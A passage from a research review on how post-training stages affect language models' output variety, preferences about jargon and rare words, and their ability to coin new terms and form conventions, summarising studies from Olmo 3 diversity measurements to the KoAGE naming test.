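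A simple account of typicality bias has trouble explaining this result. The scoring gave most weight to words that the base model rarely used, so participants leaned, if anything, towards wording less typical of the base model. The words may still have been familiar to the participants. Juzek and Ward note that almost all the words chatbots overuse were already becoming more common before chatbots arrived, and that raters tend to be young. They also suggest that people skimming an unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality.

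Participants chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison, and they suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out. If readers reward a sophisticated word only until they notice it, coined terms would be at a disadvantage because they are hard to miss.

### Jargon and rare words

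*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tests difficult vocabulary more directly. For each of 100 questions people had asked chatbots, GPT-4o rewrote an answer in technical language, then rewrote that version in plain language. In the paper's illustration, a sentence about exercise helping to maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". Three people judged each pair, and the majority preferred the jargon version 20.9% of the time. Four open reward models scored it higher 47.5% of the time on average.

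People strongly disliked needless jargon, while the reward models were close to indifferent. Bharadwaj and colleagues traced the gap to the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. Technical answers may often have won because they were more accurate or more detailed, and a reward model can't easily separate the vocabulary from those qualities. Adding training pairs in which a jargon-filled answer lost reduced the rate at which the reward models preferred jargon by about 26 points, bringing it close to the human rate.

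In RLHF, a strong human dislike of hard words may therefore never affect the assistant. However, the experiment tested established jargon that a reader could look up, not newly coined terms. The rewriting was meant to add only this jargon, so the terms made the text harder to read without any benefit.

The closest thing to a test of a coined word comes from a study with a different aim. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Eight of the ten gave more common words higher scores. After the researchers adjusted for how positive or negative each word is, this pattern held in five models. It held in only two when "greatest" was changed to "best", but in eight when the question asked about the worst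 thing.

One reward model, tested on about 256,000 tokens, gave "sonder" a score of 4.22, just behind "love" at 4.34. The writer John Koenig coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid and complex as one's own. The word also scored well as an answer to what the worst thing is, so its high score may have little to do with the question. The example shows that a reward model can score a rare word very highly, but not that it can do the same for a new one. "Sonder" had been circulating for years, and it is also a German word and prefix. A word invented today would not have been in the test, because it has no token of its own.

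When language models act as judges, familiarity seems to matter more. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that model judges favoured text they could easily predict, whether or not they had written it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examined judges' favouritism towards answers from their own model family. The geometric mean probability per token was about 50% for those answers and 25% for others, and accounting for this difference reduced the estimated favouritism by 61%. The paper leaves open whether predictability is the cause. It is probably not the only one, since *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still favoured their own work when they compared only highly predictable outputs. For reward models, *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that a related sensitivity to the styles of particular language models explained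 only about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, though the figure for individual models was 4% to 16%.

A phrase can be familiar to a model but not to a person. The pet phrases of a model in training may be predictable to a judge from the same model family but baffling to a human reader. AI judges could therefore penalise an unusual term that would help people, yet accept the model's own jargon.

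### The cost of a definition in a single comparison

Judges who compare single replies may also miss the later benefit of a new term. Suppose a term takes 30 words to define and saves 8 words each time it replaces the full description. Three uses save only 24 words, so the term doesn't shorten the text overall until the fourth use. A judge may see the term only once or twice, in a reply that is longer and harder to read than the other one.

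Raters may mark down an answer that introduces a new term because they notice the effort of learning it immediately. This is an inference that no experiment has measured, but it fits the common failures in collecting judgments that *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes. Raters under time pressure may rely on superficial features, and they tend to judge an answer with both strengths and weaknesses by whichever is most noticeable.

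The argument applies only when a reply introduces a term. Once the definition is in the conversation, a reply that uses the term is 8 words shorter than one that repeats the description, and a judge who has read the earlier messages should prefer the shorter reply. Training on such comparisons could produce a model that readily adopts a user's terms but seldom introduces its own.

However, reward models may not penalize the extra 30 words. When Bharadwaj and colleagues padded answers without adding substance, people preferred the longer version 33.7% of the time and reward models preferred it 60.1% of the time. Training with a reward model might therefore preserve a definition even if human judges found it tedious.

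An undefined term looks even better in a quick comparison because it saves 8 words starting with its first use. A hurried judge might prefer it to both the plain description and the defined term.

Still, judges who mark down unfamiliar terms are often right. The manager who reads in her model's answer that the cause is "cadence debt" has learned nothing she can use. People rejected about four in five of the jargon rewrites, which were harder to read than the originals and no more useful. Defining a term can also waste the reader's time if the term never comes up again.

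Professional writers seldom judge unusual wording in fiction to be creative. For *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), Saakyan, Kim and colleagues had 26 of them rate expressions in passages by people and by language models, which produced 8,618 ratings. An expression counted as creative if a writer found it original, sensible in itself and suited to its context. Among the quarter of expressions whose word sequences were rarest in the models' training data, only about 9% of ratings met this definition. Many rare word sequences are unremarkable, and most of these expressions were not nonsense, since writers marked only about 8% of all expressions as out of place. But in text by the open models OLMo and OLMo-2, rarer expressions were less likely to fit their context. Human writing showed no such pattern, so a judge has better reason to be suspicious of odd phrasing when a model wrote the text.

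Readers can also reward originality when it works. Saakyan and colleagues used GPT-5 to count original expressions in pairs of passages that people had already compared. Expert writers tended to prefer the passage with more of them. Members of the public showed a weaker tendency that narrowly missed statistical significance, but they did prefer passages with fewer out-of-place expressions. The two groups compared different texts, which may explain some of the difference. If the difference is real, training on ordinary raters' preferences would teach a model to avoid out-of-place expressions but do little to encourage original ones.

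## Experiments on the loss of variety after training

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) tested whether RLHF makes a model's answers more alike by comparing them after each stage of training. Earlier evidence was mostly anecdotes and a few narrow tests. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues used SFT to train the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, then continued with RLHF, using about 64,000 human comparisons. The SFT and RLHF versions each wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts.

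The RLHF version's summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning. GPT-4 also rated them higher. But there was hardly any change in how often one summary implied or contradicted another. An initial test on general instructions showed no meaningful difference in variety, possibly because the measures suit short texts and those answers were longer. A stronger KL penalty reduced variety in these runs, contrary to what the formula for the optimum predicts, and it also reduced quality.

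Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT but did not measure the base model, so their results can't show how much variety SFT had already removed. O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, looked at each step and found that SFT and reward-based training had different effects, which depended on whether they measured the variety of a model's next-token predictions or of its finished outputs.

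### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) is the most detailed study so far. It uses the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 because the model's developers released a copy after every stage of three separate training lines, all from the same base model.

The Think line writes out its reasoning before answering. Its SFT data were about 2.3 million worked answers from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line answers directly, and its 2.2 million SFT examples came from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT. Both lines then went through DPO and RLVR. For the RL-Zero line, the developers skipped SFT and DPO and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

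Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of these models on 15 tasks, from news summaries, mathematics and code to stories and contested questions of value. Each model gave 16 answers to every prompt, and four measures scored how much the 16 differed:

- The lexical score counts how many different sequences of one to five tokens appear across the 16 answers, with a correction for length.
- The semantic score uses a separate model that turns each answer into a list of numbers, placing similar meanings close together. The score is the average distance between answers, and it is 0 if they all land in the same place.
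- The Vendi score uses the same distances to estimate how many distinct answers the 16 amount to.
- The logical score uses a model that judges whether sentences from two answers imply or contradict each other.

By the semantic score, the Think line lost 62% of the base model's variety at SFT and another 4% at DPO, then regained 4% at RLVR. The Instruct line lost 38% at SFT, 23% at DPO and 5% at RLVR. The Think line finished with 38% of the base model's variety and the Instruct line with 34%, while the RL-Zero models kept 93% on average.

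Most of the loss therefore happened before either line of models had trained on any preference comparisons. Tülu 3's poems from each stage of its training showed the same pattern. If a finished chatbot seems to have a narrow range of ideas, the example answers it imitated are at least as likely to be the cause as preference training.

The Think line is weak evidence that DPO does little, because it had little variety left to lose by the time DPO began. In the Instruct line, which had more left, DPO accounted for about a third of the total loss. The effect varied widely by task. DPO removed 53% of the base model's variety on one set of news summaries, 9% on stories and 2% on a set of difficult requests from real users, but it added 21% on grade-school mathematics.

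The Instruct line's figure for SFT also needs care, because that line started from the Think line's SFT model rather than the base model. The Think model had already lost 62% of its variety, and a second round of SFT on broader data restored some of it. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of sources, and recommend that developers avoid imitating only one or two teacher models. This explanation is plausible, but the two datasets also differed in other ways, such as whether the answers included written-out reasoning, and no experiment varied the number of teachers alone.

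GPT-4.1 and a heuristic produced nearly all the preference pairs used for DPO in the Instruct line, so the 23% figure is weak evidence about the effect of human raters' preferences. The human evidence comes from Kirk and colleagues, whose RLHF model lost variety in both wording and meaning. The two studies used different models, algorithms and tasks as well as different judges, so we can't attribute the difference in their results to the judges.

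### Checkable rewards

RL-Zero's 93% suggests that checkable rewards barely reduce variety. However, these models had also changed much less in other respects, so they would be expected to keep most of their variety anyway. They solved 50% to 61% of grade-school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. An AI judge rated their stories about equal to the base model's.

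Other RLVR runs have had larger effects. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on mathematics with two common algorithms. At intervals during training, they sampled 32 answers to each of 300 training problems. Lexical, semantic and logical variety fell steadily under both algorithms. The repeated fragments were increasingly pieces of algebra and symbolic reasoning. For most problems, the solutions settled into two to four structures.

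Checkable rewards seem to reduce a model's variety mainly on the kind of work they reward, which helps reconcile these results. Zhang, Yue and colleagues measured the written-out reasoning on problems the model had trained on, where the effect was stronger than on problems it had not seen. Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' reasoning before scoring, and most of their tasks were unrelated to the RL-Zero models' rewards. On grade-school mathematics, however, they still found that RLVR reduced the Instruct line's variety by 37% of the base model's level.

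Neither study tested for new terms, so neither supports the idea that RLVR fills a model's reasoning with new vocabulary. The reasoning became more repetitive in the Qwen experiment, but some of the repeated phrases could still be invented ones.

### Fewer meanings in more varied words

Olmo 3's outputs became more varied in wording but less varied in meaning, which is the result that comes closest to addressing the question of new vocabulary. The table gives average scores over the 15 tasks, calculated from the scores Karouzos and colleagues published for each task.

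| Stage | Think, semantic | Think, lexical | Instruct, semantic | Instruct, lexical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| After SFT | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| After DPO | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| After RLVR | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

The contrast is clearest in stories. From the base model to the finished Think model, the lexical score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the semantic score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. By the Vendi score, 16 stories from the base model were equivalent to about seven distinct stories, while 16 from either finished model were equivalent to fewer than three.

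Preference training contributed to both trends. Between SFT and DPO, the average lexical score rose by about 0.05 in each model line, while the semantic score fell. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the suppression view, in which preference training pushes a model towards a small stock of familiar phrases. It fits better with a model that produces fewer ideas in more varied wording. RLVR made the wording slightly more uniform on nearly all tasks.

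In both lines, the lexical score ended lower than it began on five tasks: one set of news summaries, two of the mathematics sets and two of the coding sets. Where the score rose after the base model, part of the rise may be an artefact of repetition. The score pools the words of all 16 answers, so a story that repeats its own sentences lowers it, and base models can get stuck repeating themselves at low temperatures. At the study's temperature of 0.6, the base model's lexical score on stories was 0.23, compared with 0.36 at its recommended settings. But repetition by the base model can't explain the rise between SFT and DPO, because both of those models come after it.

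A weakness of the semantic score that matters more here is that it places texts on the same subject close together, even if they make different claims. If a manager asks 16 times why her team misses deadlines and each answer blames something different, the answers could still score as similar because they are all about missed deadlines. The logical score should detect such differences, and it fell much less. On stories, it went from 1.16 for the base model to 1.12 for Think and 1.02 for Instruct, where a score above 1 means that the texts contradict each other more than they imply each other. Kirk and colleagues also found a drop in semantic variety with no real change in logical variety. Some of what these studies call a loss of meaning may therefore be a loss of variety in subject and approach, with a smaller drop in the number of different claims.

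Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the Think models lose variety because they reason before answering. They made the models answer directly and reported that this recovered no variety on any task. They conclude that the collapse is in the model's weights and that changing how the model is used cannot fix it alone. But in their own scores for summaries of Reddit posts, the semantic score doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got worse, beating a human reference 12.5% of the time instead of 38%, so bad summaries may account for much of the gain.

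The general conclusion is too strong in any case. Switching off the reasoning is only one possible change, and another, Verbalized Sampling, recovered much of the lost variety in Tülu 3's poems.

### How much of the loss was errors

If a base model answers a question 16 times and 12 of the answers are wrong, each in a different way, training that removed those 12 would greatly reduce the measured variety without removing any useful ideas. To find out how often this happens, Karouzos and colleagues compared the variety of all the answers with the variety of the correct ones on six tasks where a program can check the answer.

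The share of the lost variety that was still missing among correct answers depended heavily on the task. It was 83% on a test of formatting instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one set of coding problems and under 10% on another. On both sets of coding problems, then, the loss was mostly the removal of programs that didn't work.

Every model's correct answers varied little. The base model got a typical grade-school problem right in 8 or 9 of 16 attempts, and by the Vendi score those correct answers were equivalent to 1.7 distinct ones. The finished models got about 15 right, equivalent to between 1.3 and 1.6 distinct answers. Variety fell, but not by much, perhaps because such problems don't allow many different solutions.

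Stories and open-ended explanations, where a new concept is most likely to appear, have no answer key, so nobody can make the same split for them. An AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so some of the base model's seven distinct stories were probably distinct because they were incoherent or ignored the prompt. These scores don't show how many of the seven were good ideas that training discarded.

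Other researchers have argued that losses like these are less serious than they look. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) found that preference-tuned models produce more variety than other models among high-quality outputs. For example, out of 16 answers each, a base model might give 4 good ones containing 3 different ideas, and a trained model might give 15 good ones containing 4. The trained model would be more useful to someone looking for ideas, but it could still score lower on overall variety because the base model's 12 bad answers also count towards that score. In the grade-school mathematics results, however, the base model gave fewer correct answers but they were more varied, so the effect probably depends on the task.

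In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) attribute much of the lost variety to quality control. They also ask whether one long answer from a trained model covers what a base model spreads over several. For example, when asked why a team misses deadlines, a base model might cite poor estimates in one answer, interruptions in another and unclear priorities in a third. A trained model might list all three every time. The usual scores would all show a collapse in variety, even though each user would see three explanations instead of one.

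This is a good objection to treating similar answers as proof that ideas have been lost, but it works best for ideas common enough to make the list. A base model that proposed an unusual fourth explanation once in 200 answers would add an idea missing from the trained model's standard list. Comparing 16 answers from each model would usually miss that explanation too, so these studies provide little evidence either way about very rare ideas.

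### Concepts, companies and human benchmarks

In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tried to measure variety in concepts directly. They used language models to simulate groups of people and tested whether the simulated members of a group thought differently from one another.

In one task, each of 150 simulated people chose a colour for each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation", and then chose again. If one person's two choices differ as much as two people's choices do, the people are interchangeable. Real people are not interchangeable, because one person's two choices agree more than different people's choices do. The other task asked questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. A statistical method used the pattern of answers to estimate the probability that the group held more than one concept of the same thing.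 For real people, this probability averaged 43% for common animals and 69% for American politicians.

Murthy and colleagues tested five pairs of open models, in which one model of each pair had gone through preference training. They tried higher temperatures and gave the simulated people different ages, jobs and home towns. No model reached the human level of variety on these tasks, and the preference-trained models were generally less varied than their counterparts.

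This is evidence against the idea that preference training affects only style, because a colour or a choice between two animals has hardly any style. It is not clean evidence about human raters, since four of the five pairs used feedback from AI models. One pair also compared a base model with a finished chatbot, so its result mixes the effects of SFT and preference training. "Conceptual diversity" here means differences in how people understand familiar words, so simulated people could disagree about the colour of obligation without any of them forming a new concept.

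Karouzos and colleagues cite two broader surveys with similar results. West and Potts (2025) found that base models produce more varied outputs than aligned models, and its title, *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, makes the stronger claim that they are also more creative. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that aligned models of many families and sizes give very similar answers to open-ended questions. One company's unusual raters could not produce a pattern that broad. It could come from preference training in general, from the text that all the companies train on, or from training one model on another's answers, and comparing finished models can't show which.

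*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, from September 2026, compares the variety in models' answers with the variety in people's answers, whereas the studies above treat more variety as better, or at least as the natural state that training disturbs. It divides how often two of a model's answers to the same question match by how often two people's answers match. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

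On three large opinion surveys, three of four small assistant models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth was close to the human level. For programming, the study compared the structure of the models' programs with that of programs people had submitted, and the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Programs from both Gemma models were less varied than the human ones, while programs from both Qwen models were more varied. All four models had been trained as assistants, so such training doesn't always leave a model less varied than people.

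The study then fine-tuned the models on human answers. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every model's typical ratio was within 10% of the human level on every survey. Training on more human programs also moved the coding ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it. However, very small amounts of data could move a model further from the human level. The model that began closest to that level on the surveys rose to a ratio of 2.22 on one of them before it recovered.

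This supports the view that the choice of SFT data matters at least as much as the method, and it shows that a narrow model can become varied again. The models had only 2 to 4 billion parameters, and the task was to reproduce a known spread of answers. More human data can teach a model the range of opinions that people already hold, but it doesn't contain concepts that nobody has yet.

### When asking no longer helps

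Training can change more than a model's defaults, so a user who asks for something else may not get it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (October 2026) showed this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* by training models to favour one side of a disagreement about values and then asking them to take the other.

Their questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable options. One option might reflect individualism, for example, and the other collectivism. The researchers used six such pairs of values and trained a separate copy of each model towards each side. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. Throughout training, they tested which option the model chose when the question was neutral and when the prompt described one side and told the model to follow it.

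Under SFT, the neutral answers moved almost entirely to the trained side within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The models could still take the other side when instructed to, as the changed-default view predicts. With more training, this ability declined under all three methods. In RLHF and DPO, a weaker KL penalty made the decline worse. The effect spread to questions about work and family, which were not in the training data. It appeared later in training when the models answered in their own words than when they chose between two options, so for a while a model might argue well for a position it would no longer select.

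Dierking and colleagues then asked the models only to identify which option matched a given side. Performance fell at a similar rate. In most of the failures, the model did not identify the required answer, and only a small share looked like a refusal to follow the instruction.

The loss was also surprisingly easy to reverse. After the researchers briefly trained Llama 3.1 models on the identification task, the models' success at both identifying and following the opposing view rose from near zero to over 90%, and they mostly kept their trained default. The two kinds of prompt used similar wording, so some of this improvement may come from practice with that wording.

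These results are evidence against the view that training only changes a model's defaults, because a request can stop working. They are also evidence against the view that training destroys the underlying knowledge, because a model that recovers so quickly had probably not lost it. The distinction may not matter to someone using a finished chatbot, who can't retrain it.

Something similar could happen to a model's ability to coin terms. A model that had learned very strongly to avoid unfamiliar terms might fail to supply one on request, or might no longer be able to tell a useful new term from a standard phrase. But the training in this experiment was far more one-sided than ordinary preference data. The chosen side won every comparison in the main experiments, whereas studies of raters suggest that preferences about wording are often close to even. The experiment shows what heavy training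 in one direction can do, but chatbots may never have been trained that heavily against unusual words.

### Variety and invention

None of the experiments on variety checked whether an answer contained a new word or a new concept, and the scores are poorly suited to finding either. Sixteen stories of about 700 words each contain roughly 56,000 of the short sequences that the lexical score counts, and a new word that appears once affects about 15 of them. One useful coinage would therefore not noticeably change the score, but a base model's score would rise if it produced a lot of misspellings.

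A high score doesn't show that a model has invented anything either, since sixteen different explanations of missed deadlines could all come from existing management books. A model that always gave the same answer could also be repeating one good new concept.

The loss of variety matters most to people who draw many answers and keep the best. Olmo 3's coding results show this on a small scale. The finished Think model solved 88% of one set of problems with one attempt at each, and the Instruct model solved 81%. With 16 attempts, Instruct overtook Think, 98% to 96%, because Think's extra attempts mostly repeated its earlier ones. Someone searching for a good new concept is in a similar position, but usually has no program to pick out the right answer. If a base model produces such a concept once in 1,000 answers and a trained model once in 100,000, the trained model is much worse for this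 purpose, even if both give nearly everyone a conventional answer. Measuring those rates would require counting coinages directly.

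## Tests of whether models coin words and keep using them

The most direct test of whether preference training suppresses new words would be to count them in one model's answers before and after the training. Researchers have counted new words in a base model and in finished assistants, but nobody seems to have published this before-and-after comparison. The existing results show what preference-trained models can do, but provide much less evidence about what the training changed.

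### New words from a base model

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, counted new words in text generated by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that had no preference training. They had it continue 1,000 passages of web text for about 1,000 words each, then searched for every word of the result in the 7.7 billion words of its training data. About 22 words in every 10,000 were new, the same rate as in the text that people had written after those passages.

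GPT-2's new words included "IKEA-ness", "Swissified" and "ridiculousities". About 96% were well formed, compared with 99% of the new words in the human text. The model did worse on meaning. For example, it described a "no-knockout" version of something in which the user could still be knocked out. In other cases the context explained the word properly, as with "co-causation" for effects whose causes act in parallel. GPT-2 put new words in quotation marks about 13 times as often as words in general, and the human writers did so about 10 times as often, so the model had apparently learned to flag new words.

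The rate overstates how often GPT-2 coined words, because many of the new words were measurements, sums of money or plurals of surnames, such as "KES50" and "Fowleses". The rate still suggests that a model trained only to predict human text produces new word forms about as often as people do, and that later training could suppress them. Repeating the count on each stage of Olmo 3 would nearly settle whether it does.

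### New words on request

Fully trained assistants readily coin new words when asked. In *How do Language Models Generate Slang*, Wu and Sun (2025) asked GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B for novel slang, with a definition and an example sentence for each term. They compared the results with 9,115 human-written entries in the Online Slang Dictionary.

The dictionary was split fairly evenly between new forms and old words in new senses. When they could choose, both models produced far more new forms. The imbalance shrank when Wu and Sun supplied a meaning from the dictionary and asked only for a term to express it, but the models still reused old words much less than people do.

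A general aversion to unfamiliar words would produce the opposite result. The request probably explains part of this result, since a model asked for novel slang may take "novel" to mean a word nobody has seen before. A dictionary also records slang that caught on, and a new sense of a familiar word may catch on more easily than a newly coined word.

GPT-4o's new words had 2.6 meaningful parts on average, compared with 2.0 for people's and 1.7 for Llama's. GPT-4o's compounds were also slightly closer in meaning to the words they were made from. Raters who dislike working out unfamiliar terms might favour such words, but Llama's compounds were no more transparent than people's, so training assistants doesn't always have this effect.

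Some of these habits can pass from one model to another by imitation. After Wu and Sun fine-tuned Llama on about 1,000 of GPT-4o's coinages, the average number of parts in its new words rose from 1.7 to 2.0. Fine-tuning on human slang raised it only to 1.8. A model whose SFT data came from another model could therefore learn a style of coining words before any preference training.

The topics differed too. Human slang was often about sex, money and other people, while GPT-4o's was about energy, enthusiasm and playful laughter. Wu and Sun suggest that RLHF may have steered the models away from offensive subjects, but they didn't test this. If they are right, RLHF has limited what the models invent words for without reducing how many words they invent.

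A smaller study, *Lexical Creativity of Large Language Models* by Reșceanu, Dinu and Florescu, assessed the quality of words that 24 models had coined with the suffixes "-ish" and "-able". It reports scores for 12 of the words, with up to six points for correct formation and six for creativity. "Gleamish" got 6 for formation and 3 for creativity, and "pawprintable" got 4 and 5. The five "-ish" words were all perfectly formed but mostly predictable. The "-able" words were more inventive, but some were malformed, such as "wobbleble".

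Twelve examples scored by the researchers themselves can't establish how models behave in general. The researchers also gave "wobbleble" the same creativity score as "gleamish", and their scores didn't take into account whether a word named something that needed a name.

### Naming something in a group

A better test gives a model something to name and a reason to mention it repeatedly, without asking it for a word. *KoAGE*, the Korean test published in autumn 2026, does this with simulated communities. Kim and colleagues picked 25 recent Korean words whose origins they could trace and reconstructed the circumstances in which people coined each one. In one case, members of a community discuss which Buddhist-themed goods sold well at a fair and how young customers reacted.

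Four copies of a model then chat as members of the community for twelve episodes. Their instructions describe the thing without naming it and add that no fixed word for it exists yet. Afterwards each copy separately reports whether a name emerged, and a session succeeds if at least two of the four agree. Kim and colleagues excluded the cases where a model could already define the real word, leaving 18 to 25 cases per model.

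With only this, three recent models settled on a name in 8–24% of sessions. Giving the members personalities and a shared way of talking raised the rate to 38–84%. Kim and colleagues then added a sentence in which they told the models that Korean speakers often make new words for long expressions and listed four common ways of doing it. The rate rose to 88–94%.

A model that rarely coins a name in a bare chat nearly always coins one after a hint, which counts against the strong suppression view and fits the changed-default view better. But the low rate without a hint doesn't show that training lowered it, because nobody ran the same chats with base models or with people. Korean speakers eventually named all 25 things, but Kim and colleagues chose them for that reason, and most human conversations about them presumably produced no new word either.

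Kim and colleagues tested 21 models using both the personalities and the extra sentence. The table shows results for eight of them, including the results under two stricter ways of counting.

| Model | At least two copies share a name | All four share it | At least two share it, and it is a single word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 4% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 55% | 77% |
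| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96% | 88% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 100% | 95% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 44% | 24% | 24% |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 60% | 12% | 32% |

The proprietary models of 2025 and 2026 succeeded in 65% to 100% of sessions. The open models, most of which were much smaller, succeeded in 0% to 60%. The stricter counts make little difference to the best models and matter most for the open models, because the "name" that two copies of an open model shared was often just a descriptive phrase.

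The newest assistants do best, whereas they should do worst if each generation of preference training suppressed coinage further. This is weak evidence about the training because newer models are also better at almost everything else. GPT-3.5 Turbo could define fewer than 1% of the Korean words that had appeared before its training data ended, so it may have failed because it knew too little Korean. The smaller differences in the table mean little because there were so few cases and only one main run per model. GPT-4o's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 39%.

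The names were not always new. In 47% of GPT-5.6 sol's sessions, the copies arrived at the word that Korean speakers had coined or something very close to it, and in 26% the match was exact. Kim and colleagues had excluded words that the model could define, but a model may have partly learned a word that it can't define on request. The test can't distinguish this from the possibility that the description and setting suggest one obvious name, which the model coined independently.

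The prompt also affected the kind of word the models coined. Abbreviations made up 32% of the communities' names but only 18% of the human coinages for the same things. When Kim and colleagues reworded the extra sentence to mention only ways of shortening, the communities' share rose to 44%. Conversation also seems to have an effect, because a single model that received only the description and had to coin a word on its own produced abbreviations 7% of the time and preferred blends, which join pieces of two words. Kim and colleagues suggest that the communities may have been shortening what they said often, as people do.

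Some models propose names more often than others, even if they all adopt them. Kim and colleagues ran 32 sessions with one copy each of GPT-5.6 sol, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and Solar Pro 4. The models settled on a shared name in 31 sessions, and GPT-5.6 sol or Gemini 3 Flash had proposed it in 25 of those. Yet groups of four copies of Claude Sonnet 5 settled on a shared name in 96% of sessions. A model that seldom introduces a term in a mixed group may just be accepting another model's term before proposing its own.

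The agents kept using the names they coined. In 97% of the proprietary models' successful sessions, at least two copies had used the name in the chat before anyone asked about it, so they had not invented it for the final interview. In 88%, the name came up in three or more later episodes. But twelve short episodes are a limited test of whether a word lasts, and Kim and colleagues decline to call the results established conventions. They also scored whether the copies shared a name, but did not separately score whether the copies meant the same thing by it.

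All of this concerns words for things that the researchers had already picked out and described. A model could therefore coin a word for a trend without having noticed the trend. *KoAGE* is good evidence that recent assistants can coin words, but it provides very little evidence about whether they form new concepts.

### Settling on a short name

Research on conventions, by contrast, mostly ignores whether a word is new. In a naming game, for example, agents have to converge on a label for something. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) used this method to study conventions in populations of language models, but Kim and colleagues point out that the signals were artificial. Such a game can show that models agree on a label, but not that they can build a meaningful word.

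In repeated reference games, players use ordinary language. The speaker sees which of several similar pictures is the target and describes it so that the listener can pick it out. People start with long descriptions, but as the same pictures recur, they shorten each description to a brief phrase and keep using it. Outside the laboratory, a patient who first asks a nurse for the back-pain medicine in the small blue bottle will ask for "back meds" a week later.

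Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, had five models play the speaker in a game where they described four pictures six times each. None behaved like people. GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Opus wrote longer descriptions as the game went on and kept introducing new words for the same picture. The two open models, IDEFICS and LLaVA, mostly repeated themselves.

Hua and Artzi then tried increasingly explicit instructions. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude shortened their messages when told to, but they kept changing the words, so the listener had to work out each description afresh. They settled on stable short names only when the prompt also told them to reuse words from their earlier messages and to stop changing a message once it could get no shorter. GPT-4 did much better as a listener, becoming more accurate as its partner's descriptions got shorter, so it could follow conventions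 that it was not inclined to establish itself.

Those models are now several generations old, but *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) found the same problem in GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. This version of the game used words instead of pictures. A speaker might have to identify a dustpan without saying "dustpan" or "pan".

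Hua and colleagues then used preference training to fix it. They searched 2,000 television scripts for things characters mentioned more than once. For a later mention, the preferred text was the short form the character used, and the rejected text repeated the long first description. For a first mention they reversed this, so that the model wouldn't use a short name before its partner could understand it. This gave about 21,000 pairs, none from reference games. They also taught the model to write a special marker before each repeat mention.

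After training, Gemma's messages shrank by 26% over the six rounds, from 42 characters to 31, and Llama's by 14%, from 48 to 42. Both models also changed their wording less from round to round. Training barely changed their scores on a general test of ability, with Gemma's rising by 0.2 points and Llama's falling by 0.8.

People still did much better, ending at about 17 characters. This comparison somewhat overstates the human advantage, because Hua and colleagues removed the 35.5% of human players who kept changing their descriptions. They thought these players had misread the instructions, which is plausible, but the human figure therefore covers only people who had formed conventions.

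Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, got a larger effect without any examples of people forming conventions. They had the base version of Gemma 3 12B play picture games with another model. At each turn the speaker produced four descriptions. They ranked the shortest one that led the listener to the right picture above every description that was longer or that failed.

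The trained model then played with people. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter while the listeners' success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, abstract shapes that have no standard names, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. Both parts of the rule were necessary. A model trained only for success used 7% more words as the game went on, and a model trained only for brevity became hard to understand.

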